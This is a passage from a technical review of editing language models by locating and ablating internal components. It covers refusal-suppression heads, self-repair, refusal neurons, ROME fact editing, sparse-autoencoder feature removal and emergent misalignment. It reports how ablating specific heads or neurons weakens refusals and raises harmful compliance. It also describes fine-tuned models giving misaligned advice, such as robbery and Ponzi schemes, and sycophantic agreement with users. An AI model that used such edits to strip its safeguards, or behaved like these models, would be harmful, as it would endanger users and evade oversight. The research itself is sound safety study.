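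The method came closer to real removal in a much smaller network that classifies handwritten digits. Cutting 400 of 38,000 connections, chosen using 30 examples of the digit 3, lowered accuracy on new 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. The researchers had paired the digits so that each pair shared an output, which meant the cuts could not succeed just by disconnecting the output for 3.

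### Attention heads that suppress refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often comply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a probe on 256 examples. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the vector at one token position in the last layer and estimates the probability that the model will refuse. It was more than 95% accurate on new examples.

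The researchers then applied the probe at every token of the model's reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-behaved models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning and opens the answer. Well-behaved models showed little or no drop. Because the closing tokens are the same for harmful and harmless requests, the researchers suspected that the drop was caused by attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions.

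The probe may partly be detecting a harmful subject instead of an upcoming refusal, because all of its examples of refusals came from harmful prompts and all of its examples of normal answers came from harmless ones. The high readings during the reasoning are therefore weaker evidence of an intention to refuse than the researchers suggest.

To find the responsible heads, Yin and colleagues tested one head at a time, setting the other heads in its layer to zero and giving the probe the resulting output at the position of the drop. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads. They multiplied the output of the chosen heads by a factor γ, where 1 leaves a head unchanged and 0 ablates it. They also rescaled the result to keep its overall size stable, since a sudden change can make the generated text collapse.

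Ablating 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%. For comparison, two DeepSeek models that the researchers later fine-tuned had shares of 19% to 38% before fine-tuning, depending on the model and the set of prompts. It is unclear whether the 3% is of all the model's heads or only of those identified as suppressing refusal.

Ablating 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but that figure comes only from the probe. Yin and colleagues generated text only with 1% and 3% of heads ablated, because they expected that ablating many more might cause generation to collapse. They don't report where the collapse begins or what it looks like. They also report no control in which random heads were ablated, and no test of whether the ablated model could still reason or answer harmless questions.

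The researchers did not recommend ablation as the remedy, for three reasons. Removing a head can harm unrelated abilities, because the same activations carry information for many tasks. Other components can compensate for the missing heads. Existing software for running models would need changes to support this kind of intervention.

They used the probe to choose training data instead. From about 40,000 safety examples, they selected the 700 whose refusal score dropped most from its peak during the reasoning to the end. After fine-tuning on these, the two DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to 3–6% of harmful prompts, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by one point or less. Fine-tuning on all 40,000 examples reduced harmful answers further, to 1–2.5%, but lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 2 to 2.5 points.

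### How other components compensate for a missing head

The compensation that worried Yin and colleagues is called self-repair. Researchers measure it by separating two effects that a component has on a logit, the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities.

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit, with every other component held fixed. Researchers can calculate it because the final logit is approximately the sum of all the components' contributions. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the component and let the outputs of later components change in response.

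In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers at Google DeepMind applied resample ablation to one whole layer at a time in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that depend on it.

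To find out what made up the difference, they measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before), summed over all later layers.

In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention heads of layer 18, the attention heads of layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer. Late MLP blocks also helped compensate for ablations. These blocks normally lower the logit of the leading token, which the researchers call erasure, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that had promoted the token was ablated. In the middle layers, where both effects were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

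Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined single heads instead of whole layers, and general text instead of factual prompts. Their main tests used a million tokens from the training data of the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, and they found the same pattern in GPT-2 and Llama. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

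Self-repair can mislead a developer who ranks components by ablating them one at a time. Suppose three heads, A, B and C, together make a model prefer a harmful answer to a refusal by 3.0 logits. Head C normally contributes little, but it contributes more when A is ablated.

| Heads ablated | A adds | B adds | C adds | Preference for the harmful answer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | |
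| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Head A contributes 2.0 to the preference, but ablating it lowers the preference by only 0.6, because head C makes up 1.4, or 70% of the loss. A therefore looks less important than B, which contributes less than half as much. B is still the right choice if the developer may ablate only one head. If the developer may ablate two, choosing the top two from the individual tests (B and A) lowers the preference by 1.4, while ablating A and C lowers it by 2.2, even though C looked the least important when tested individually.

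How researchers choose components determines how exposed an edit is to this problem. Yin and colleagues scored each head by its own output, which would identify A as important despite self-repair but miss C, because C does little in the intact model. Li and colleagues trained all their cuts together, so any compensation for one cut showed up in the loss. Training could then adjust the mask to cut the backup as well, but they did not check whether this happened.

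Some self-repair needs no backup at all. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. If the head is in the last layer and nothing after it can react, Rushing and Nanda show that

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE,

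where S and S′ are the sizes by which the model divides the stream before and after ablation. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution.

In many layers, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, because the fractions for individual tokens varied so widely that they had to cap them between 0% and 100%. The effect of rescaling also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, rescaling enlarged the remaining signal on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation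 sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit, and that causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x. Ablating the head removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single such neuron often made up for 10% or more of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Developers therefore couldn't prevent self-repair by ablating a short, fixed list of backup neurons.

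Researchers don't know why models develop this ability. They had suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the rest learn to work without them, but Chinchilla 7B developed the ability without it. The DeepMind researchers speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have a similar effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving a running guess at the next token, so if one head is missing, a later head can correct the error it would have corrected. They also note that some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against this idea.

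Self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablating an important component normally still has some effect. The amount of self-repair also varied widely between tokens. There was almost none on some, while on others it exceeded the ablated head's original contribution and the model did better without the head. A safety edit that works on average may therefore do nothing on some prompts.

### Refusal that forms again after retraining

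Retraining can also move a behaviour to other components. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, deliberately used this to strengthen refusal. They first confirmed that the models they studied relied heavily on one direction in the residual stream to refuse requests. In four models, projecting out that direction alone made harmful answers much more common, and any other refusal features the models had did not compensate for its loss.

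The researchers then repeated three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model refusing.
2. Project out that direction, and all those found earlier, at every layer and token position whenever the model reads a harmful prompt.
3. With those directions still blocked, fine-tune the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests, while keeping its answers to 4,700 harmless ones close to the original.

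In each round, the model had to relearn refusal along a new direction. The finished models had several directions, each able to trigger refusal on its own. Across six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average. Updating about 5% of the parameters worked as well as updating all of them.

The behaviour that came back here was desirable, but the procedure doesn't depend on that. If developers ablate the components behind an unwanted behaviour and later training rewards that behaviour, the model could rebuild it in other components. Checking that the original components were still off would not detect this. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen by accident, because Coalson and Hong trained directly on refusals, whereas a developer's later fine-tuning may be unrelated to the removed behaviour.

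### Neurons that control how a refusal is worded

Even a large and specific effect on refusals may be only a change in their wording. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the neurons behind refusal in Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. They ran 16 harmful prompts through the model twice, once as written and once with letters swapped inside the key words, and recorded how each neuron's activation changed. They multiplied this change by how strongly the neuron's output favours the first word of a refusal, such as "Sorry", over the first word of a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then ablated the 50 neurons with the largest products, out of 350,208.

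Ablating the neurons reduced the model's preference for refusal words by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful prompts from another collection, the reduction was 57%. By these measures, the neurons appear to be the source of the model's safety.

The full answers were much less alarming. Ablation changed the type of response to 80% of 520 harmful requests, but most often the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the request was illegal and unethical. Only three answers complied, and all three included disclaimers. The warnings persisted even after the researchers ablated 500 neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control the form of the model's refusal, and that its reluctance to help has other causes.

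Another result in the same paper conflicts with this one, unless the researchers labeled answers differently for the two. The model originally refused 14 of the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, and the researchers counted 12 of those 14 as changing to compliance after the ablation. They generated only 60 tokens per answer for this test, and may have counted any answer that did not open with a refusal as compliant.

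The choice of measure matters because many safety tests count phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and would record most of the changed answers as failures even though they gave no harmful help. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) found a similar gap between lost refusals and harmful answers. Ablating a small set of neurons cut refusals counted by keyword by more than half in most of the Llama and Qwen models tested, while scores on a rubric for harmful compliance rose by an average of only 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen. The Qwen figure suggests that some of the lost refusals became harmful answers, so it would be unsafe to assume that refusal neurons generally affect only wording.

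The effect also varied between models. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the neurons the method selected had no effect on the preference for refusal words. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating 50 neurons changed 5 of 12 refusals to compliance. Ablating 1,000 changed all 12, but about half of the answers were garbled.

Liu and colleagues found a more serious side effect when they applied the method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In their test, Qwen3.5-2B first answered a factual question correctly, and the user then objected and proposed a wrong answer. The model gave in on 11 of 30 questions before the researchers ablated 20 neurons, and on none afterward.

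Some of the same neurons were needed to correct users. In a test of 200 prompts that began with a false claim, the unedited model corrected the claim 51.5% of the time. Ablating 10 neurons reduced this to zero. The researchers' explanation is that these neurons make the model reverse a claim it has just read, which helps when the claim is a user's mistake but does harm when it is the model's own correct answer. Doubling the activations of 10 neurons instead of ablating them raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%. The ablation looked completely successful on the questions in which users disputed correct answers, so those questions alone would not have revealed that the model had stopped correcting users.

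## Editing facts where tracing locates them

Researchers usually look for the components behind a behaviour on the assumption that finding them shows where to intervene. Facts are a good test of this assumption. A language model can recall thousands of them, each with a right answer, so researchers can locate each fact, edit the model in different places, and check whether edits work better at the location they identified. These edits rewrite a component's weights instead of ablating it, but both methods depend on locating the component first.

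### Tracing and rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researchers record its activations at every layer and token.
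2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one vector from the clean run, at one layer and one token.

The effect of that vector is

P(Seattle, with noise and the vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

For example, if noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05, and restoring one vector raises it to 0.45, the effect is 0.40. Tracing thus restores one part of a damaged run, unlike ablation, which damages one part of a working model.

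Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP blocks had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

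They then built an editing method on this conclusion, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. The activations of the block's neurons form a key k, and the block's output Wk is the value stored under that key. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle" and average the neurons' activations at the last token. Call the result k\*.
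2. Find the new value. Search for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
3. Write the pair into the weights. Replace W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) and C is a matrix that describes how keys vary across Wikipedia text.

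The edited matrix returns exactly v\* for the key k\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The edit doesn't affect another subject if its ratio is zero, but a subject with a ratio of 0.3 receives 30% of the push from Seattle towards Paris. The edit may therefore also change where the model places landmarks with similar keys.

Meng and colleagues tested for this with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and prompts about similar subjects. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in 99.9% of cases and on 99.1% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the true answer was more likely on 78.9% of prompts, down from 83.0% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer inserted the false statements about as reliably but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 10.3%.

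ROME worked best, on average, in the middle layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

### Edits that work where the fact is not stored

Averages can agree even if tracing gives no useful information about any particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by

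(p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at a given layer should score higher for facts with a strong tracing effect there.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that researchers normally edit, yet edits at those usual layers still worked.

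The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures make tracing look slightly worse than it is, because the average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. For success on rephrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance. Adding tracing raised this to 30.3%, so tracing was a poor guide even when the layer left more variance unexplained.

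Hase and colleagues also tested other kinds of edit, of which erasure was the closest to a safety edit. Erasure lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. Across four editing methods, tracing explained at most 0.3 points of additional variance in erasure scores. The most it explained in any task was 3.2 points, in one the researchers had designed to resemble tracing, where they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Locating facts by zero ablation of MLP outputs predicted edit success no better than tracing did.

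Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information travels as the model processes a prompt, which is not necessarily where an edit would best change the answer. Information about a fact builds up in the residual stream over several layers, and an edit elsewhere may add a signal strong enough to override it. Many layers could store a given fact, even though only some do. Hase and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one objection they raise is that later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, so one would expect the position of an edit to matter more.

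### Later tests of tracing

Tracing can still identify good layers to edit on average, but not reliably. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Like Meng and colleagues' analysis, these correlations compare layers, so even the high one doesn't contradict the result for individual facts. The researchers chose which layers to edit by trying edits at different places and measuring the results.

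Using tracing to choose which layers to edit had a modest advantage in Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on a fine-grained test of generalisation, against 70.9 for the last three layers. However, the traced layers did slightly worse on a fine-grained test of side effects. The last three layers are also a weak alternative to compare them with.

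The traced location can also change with the wording of the prompt. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was phrased. Further training can also move the location. *Moir* (2026) found that training Qwen3 to follow instructions shifted the layer with the strongest effect from 8 to 14. A developer who traces a base model would therefore need to repeat the tracing on the chat model.

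Researchers also often treat a successful edit as proof that they found the right components. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to their outputs. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure on 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect.

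Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at a given set of heads. Random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training the output weights of every head. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five did equally well. Training can evidently write a behaviour into heads that had no special role in it. Ablation is much less able to do this, so a control with random components is still informative for ablation. For a trained edit, the control is fair only if the random components get the same training.

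### Choosing the components that look up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem is the kind of localisation researchers have used. Earlier work had identified two stages in how models recall facts. MLP blocks in the early and middle layers look up information about the subject and add it to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLP blocks extract the relevant part and turn it into an answer. Tracing measures effects on the answer, so it tends to pick components from the second stage. Editing those components could block one route to the answer while the earlier MLP blocks still add the fact to the residual stream.

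The researchers tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact and a set of 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players. To find the lookup stage for athletes, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer's activations. Probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLP blocks in those layers. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to change or remove facts, while training them to preserve other facts and ordinary text prediction.

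In one task, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The researchers trained it with prompts of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", then tested it with multiple-choice questions.

| Components trained | Basketball players, training prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
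| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Fact-lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

All figures are accuracies, and lower is better in the first two columns. On the training prompt, the components found by causal tracing did much better than random ones. On multiple-choice questions they did no better than random ones, and the model still named basketball most of the time. Training the fact-lookup blocks removed the answer in both formats, but training the whole model worked nearly as well, and both results are below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. In this task, localising by output was much worse than not localising at all, and localising by mechanism was only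 slightly better.

The advantage was larger when Guo and colleagues assigned new sports to 16 or 64 individual athletes. On multiple-choice questions, the fact-lookup edit led the other localisation methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. On CounterFact, it also gave the best results on multiple-choice questions and, in most comparisons, on rephrased prompts.

For the relearning test, they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals little about another's, so correct answers on the second half suggest that the original knowledge survived the edit. This test partly replaces the comparison with a data-filtered model. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Here too, training the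 whole model or even random components was competitive with fact lookup, according to the paper's appendix. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

Probe results supported the proposed explanation. After edits guided by tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers for almost every edited athlete, even though the model gave a different answer. The original sport was much harder to read after fact-lookup edits.

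A tracing result therefore shows that a component carries information the model uses to answer the tested prompts, but not that the component is the best place to edit or that an edit there will remove the information. Knowing what the component does is more useful, because an edit at the source of the information can affect every later component that uses it. But Guo and colleagues could choose components this way only because earlier researchers had worked out how models recall facts. Nobody has a comparable account for most unsafe behaviours. Without one, developers would need to compare a localised edit with the same training applied to random components and to the whole model, using rephrased prompts and a relearning test.

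### Related facts left inconsistent

Even an edit that holds when the prompt is rephrased may leave the model's answers inconsistent. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test of such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

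Three editing methods, including ROME, had average scores between 38% and 66% across the models tested. The models performed well with other names for the same subject, but poorly with other changes. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 26.5% of questions about logical consequences and about 38% of questions that combined the new fact with another one.

The edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. For example, editing a model to say that the singer Prince has a new sibling should not change its answer about who his mother was. On questions of this kind, GPT-2 XL was right only 37.6% of the time after ROME edits. CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects would not detect this damage, because it affects other facts about the edited subject.

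Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. But a prompt can't replace an edit when the aim is to remove knowledge, because the user can leave it out. The results also suggest that even after losing one dangerous fact, a model may retain others from which a user can work it out.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a more recent approach that trains the model to reason with new facts instead of only repeating them. The training uses stories that contain the new facts and questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer. The edited models applied the facts to related questions better than models edited with competing methods, with no loss on MMLU.

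### Damage from repeated edits

A company that fixes problems as users report them would edit the same model many times. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that, as edits accumulate, a model can slowly lose earlier edits and some of its general ability. It can then abruptly stop working, and further edits fail too.

How soon this happens depends on the method. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each edit over several layers and can insert many facts at once. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, LLaMA models collapsed within 100 successive MEMIT edits and scored zero on GSM8K. AlphaEdit, which constrains each new edit to protect earlier ones, preserved most general abilities over the same number of edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) extended the sequence to 10,000 edits and found that both methods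 failed after about 2,000. Inserting all 10,000 facts in one batch still worked, so developers may get better results by collecting their edits and applying them together.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace the collapse to a few directions along which each weight matrix acts most strongly. General ability depends heavily on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting them preserved much of the models' ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a separate memory instead of changing the main weights. After 5,000 edits, the edited model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. Both results come from the methods' own developers.

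The usual tests of editing can miss severe damage to a model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, MMLU scores fell to chance, yet every edit still counted as successful and unrelated facts appeared unharmed.

Adding MMLU to the tests would catch those failures but not a subtler one. Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions about unedited facts, each with a passage that asserted a different answer, and measured how strongly the model preferred its own answer. Before editing, this preference varied widely from fact to fact. After 1,000 edits with a cautiously tuned adapter, the variation shrank by 36%, although the MMLU score was the same to four decimal places. The model also became worse at judging which of its answers to withhold. A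 random weight change of the same size had almost no effect on that judgement, so the edits themselves caused the damage.

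## Suppressing learned features behind biased or misaligned behaviour

A bias or harmful attitude can affect a model's answers on any subject, and developers may not know which concepts in the model produce it. Researchers know which prompts to trace when they are looking for a fact, because a fact concerns a particular subject. For biases and attitudes, sparse autoencoders give developers a list of features to inspect, so a person can pick out and suppress those the model shouldn't be using.

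### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Researchers turned to features because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses a different combination of neurons for each concept. Each neuron would then help represent several concepts, and ablating it would damage all of them.

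A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It takes an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ) for each feature i, and

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is the direction in which it pushes the stream. The autoencoder learns all the other quantities (eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c) by minimising

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

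The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of x. The second penalises activity, so that only a few of the many features are active on any token. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. To work out what a feature represents, they read the texts on which it is most active and check which words it makes more likely.

Researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution: x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ. This is more precise than projecting out the direction dᵢ. Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and activation 2, while feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1. If c is zero, x = (2.6, 0.8). Ablating feature 1 leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is feature 2's contribution. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which reduces feature 2's contribution along its own direction from 1 to 0.64.

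In practice, the autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, is never perfect. The ablation formula leaves the error, x − x̂, in the stream because replacing x with an imperfect copy would do additional damage. But if the autoencoder captured only part of a concept, the rest survives the ablation as part of that error.

A feature's description may also be a poor guide to what suppressing it will do. Researchers writing for Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they multiplied its activation by a negative number. For the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all looked related to blue, but closer inspection showed that one wasn't specific to blue. The researchers picked groups with this property,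 so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

Setting a feature to zero can also be too weak. When Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove biology knowledge by suppressing related features, setting them to zero was ineffective, and they had to use negative values instead. Suppressing several features at once removed knowledge of more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

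### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A classifier can learn to rely on an irrelevant cue if that cue always occurs with the intended one in its training data. The usual remedy is to collect data in which the two cues appear separately, but developers may not have any. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed an alternative called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person examines the features that a classifier relies on and removes the irrelevant ones.

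They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using short biographies and the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The test set was balanced, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. SHIFT then took four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's output, and keep those with a large effect.
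2. Have a person inspect these features and mark the ones that have nothing to do with the task.
3. Ablate the marked features.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still ablated.

Ablating every feature in turn would be slow, so the first step estimates each feature's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the activation does. Ablating a feature with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 should change the output by about −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. Marks and colleagues improved this estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the original activation and zero.

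The first step left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of features a person using SHIFT might remove.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
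| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Gender-related neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features judged irrelevant ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

All figures are for the balanced test set, where the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. The groups are the four combinations of gender and profession. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used. Ablating random features had no effect, so the improvement came from the choice of features. After retraining, the classifier matched the oracle's overall accuracy but remained slightly less accurate on the worst-performing group.

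The retraining step is also a partial test of relearning. Gender still predicted every label in the retraining data, so the classifier would have used gender again if it had been easy to read from the remaining activations. But the classifier's agreement with gender fell to 52%. Marks and colleagues retrained only the classifier, not Pythia, and fine-tuning the whole model might have rebuilt the gender signal in other features.

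Ablation alone was less effective in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, where it raised accuracy on profession from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining with the features still ablated raised it to 95.0%, the same as the oracle's.

SHIFT works only if a person can tell which features are irrelevant to the task. That is easy when the task is to recognise a profession and the feature detects the word "she". It would be harder for a chat model suspected of deceiving users, because the model also needs features related to deception to write a detective story or warn someone about a scam.

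### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that develops when a model is fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area. Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) discovered it after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The harm therefore came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions rather than from the code itself.

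The effect also occurs outside programming. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The paper also reports emergent misalignment in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers instead of giving it examples to copy, and in models that had received no safety training.

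To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They first picked the features whose activity had changed most between the two models. They then generated many answers while steering the model with each feature, meaning that they added a multiple of its direction to the activations:

x′ = x + αd.

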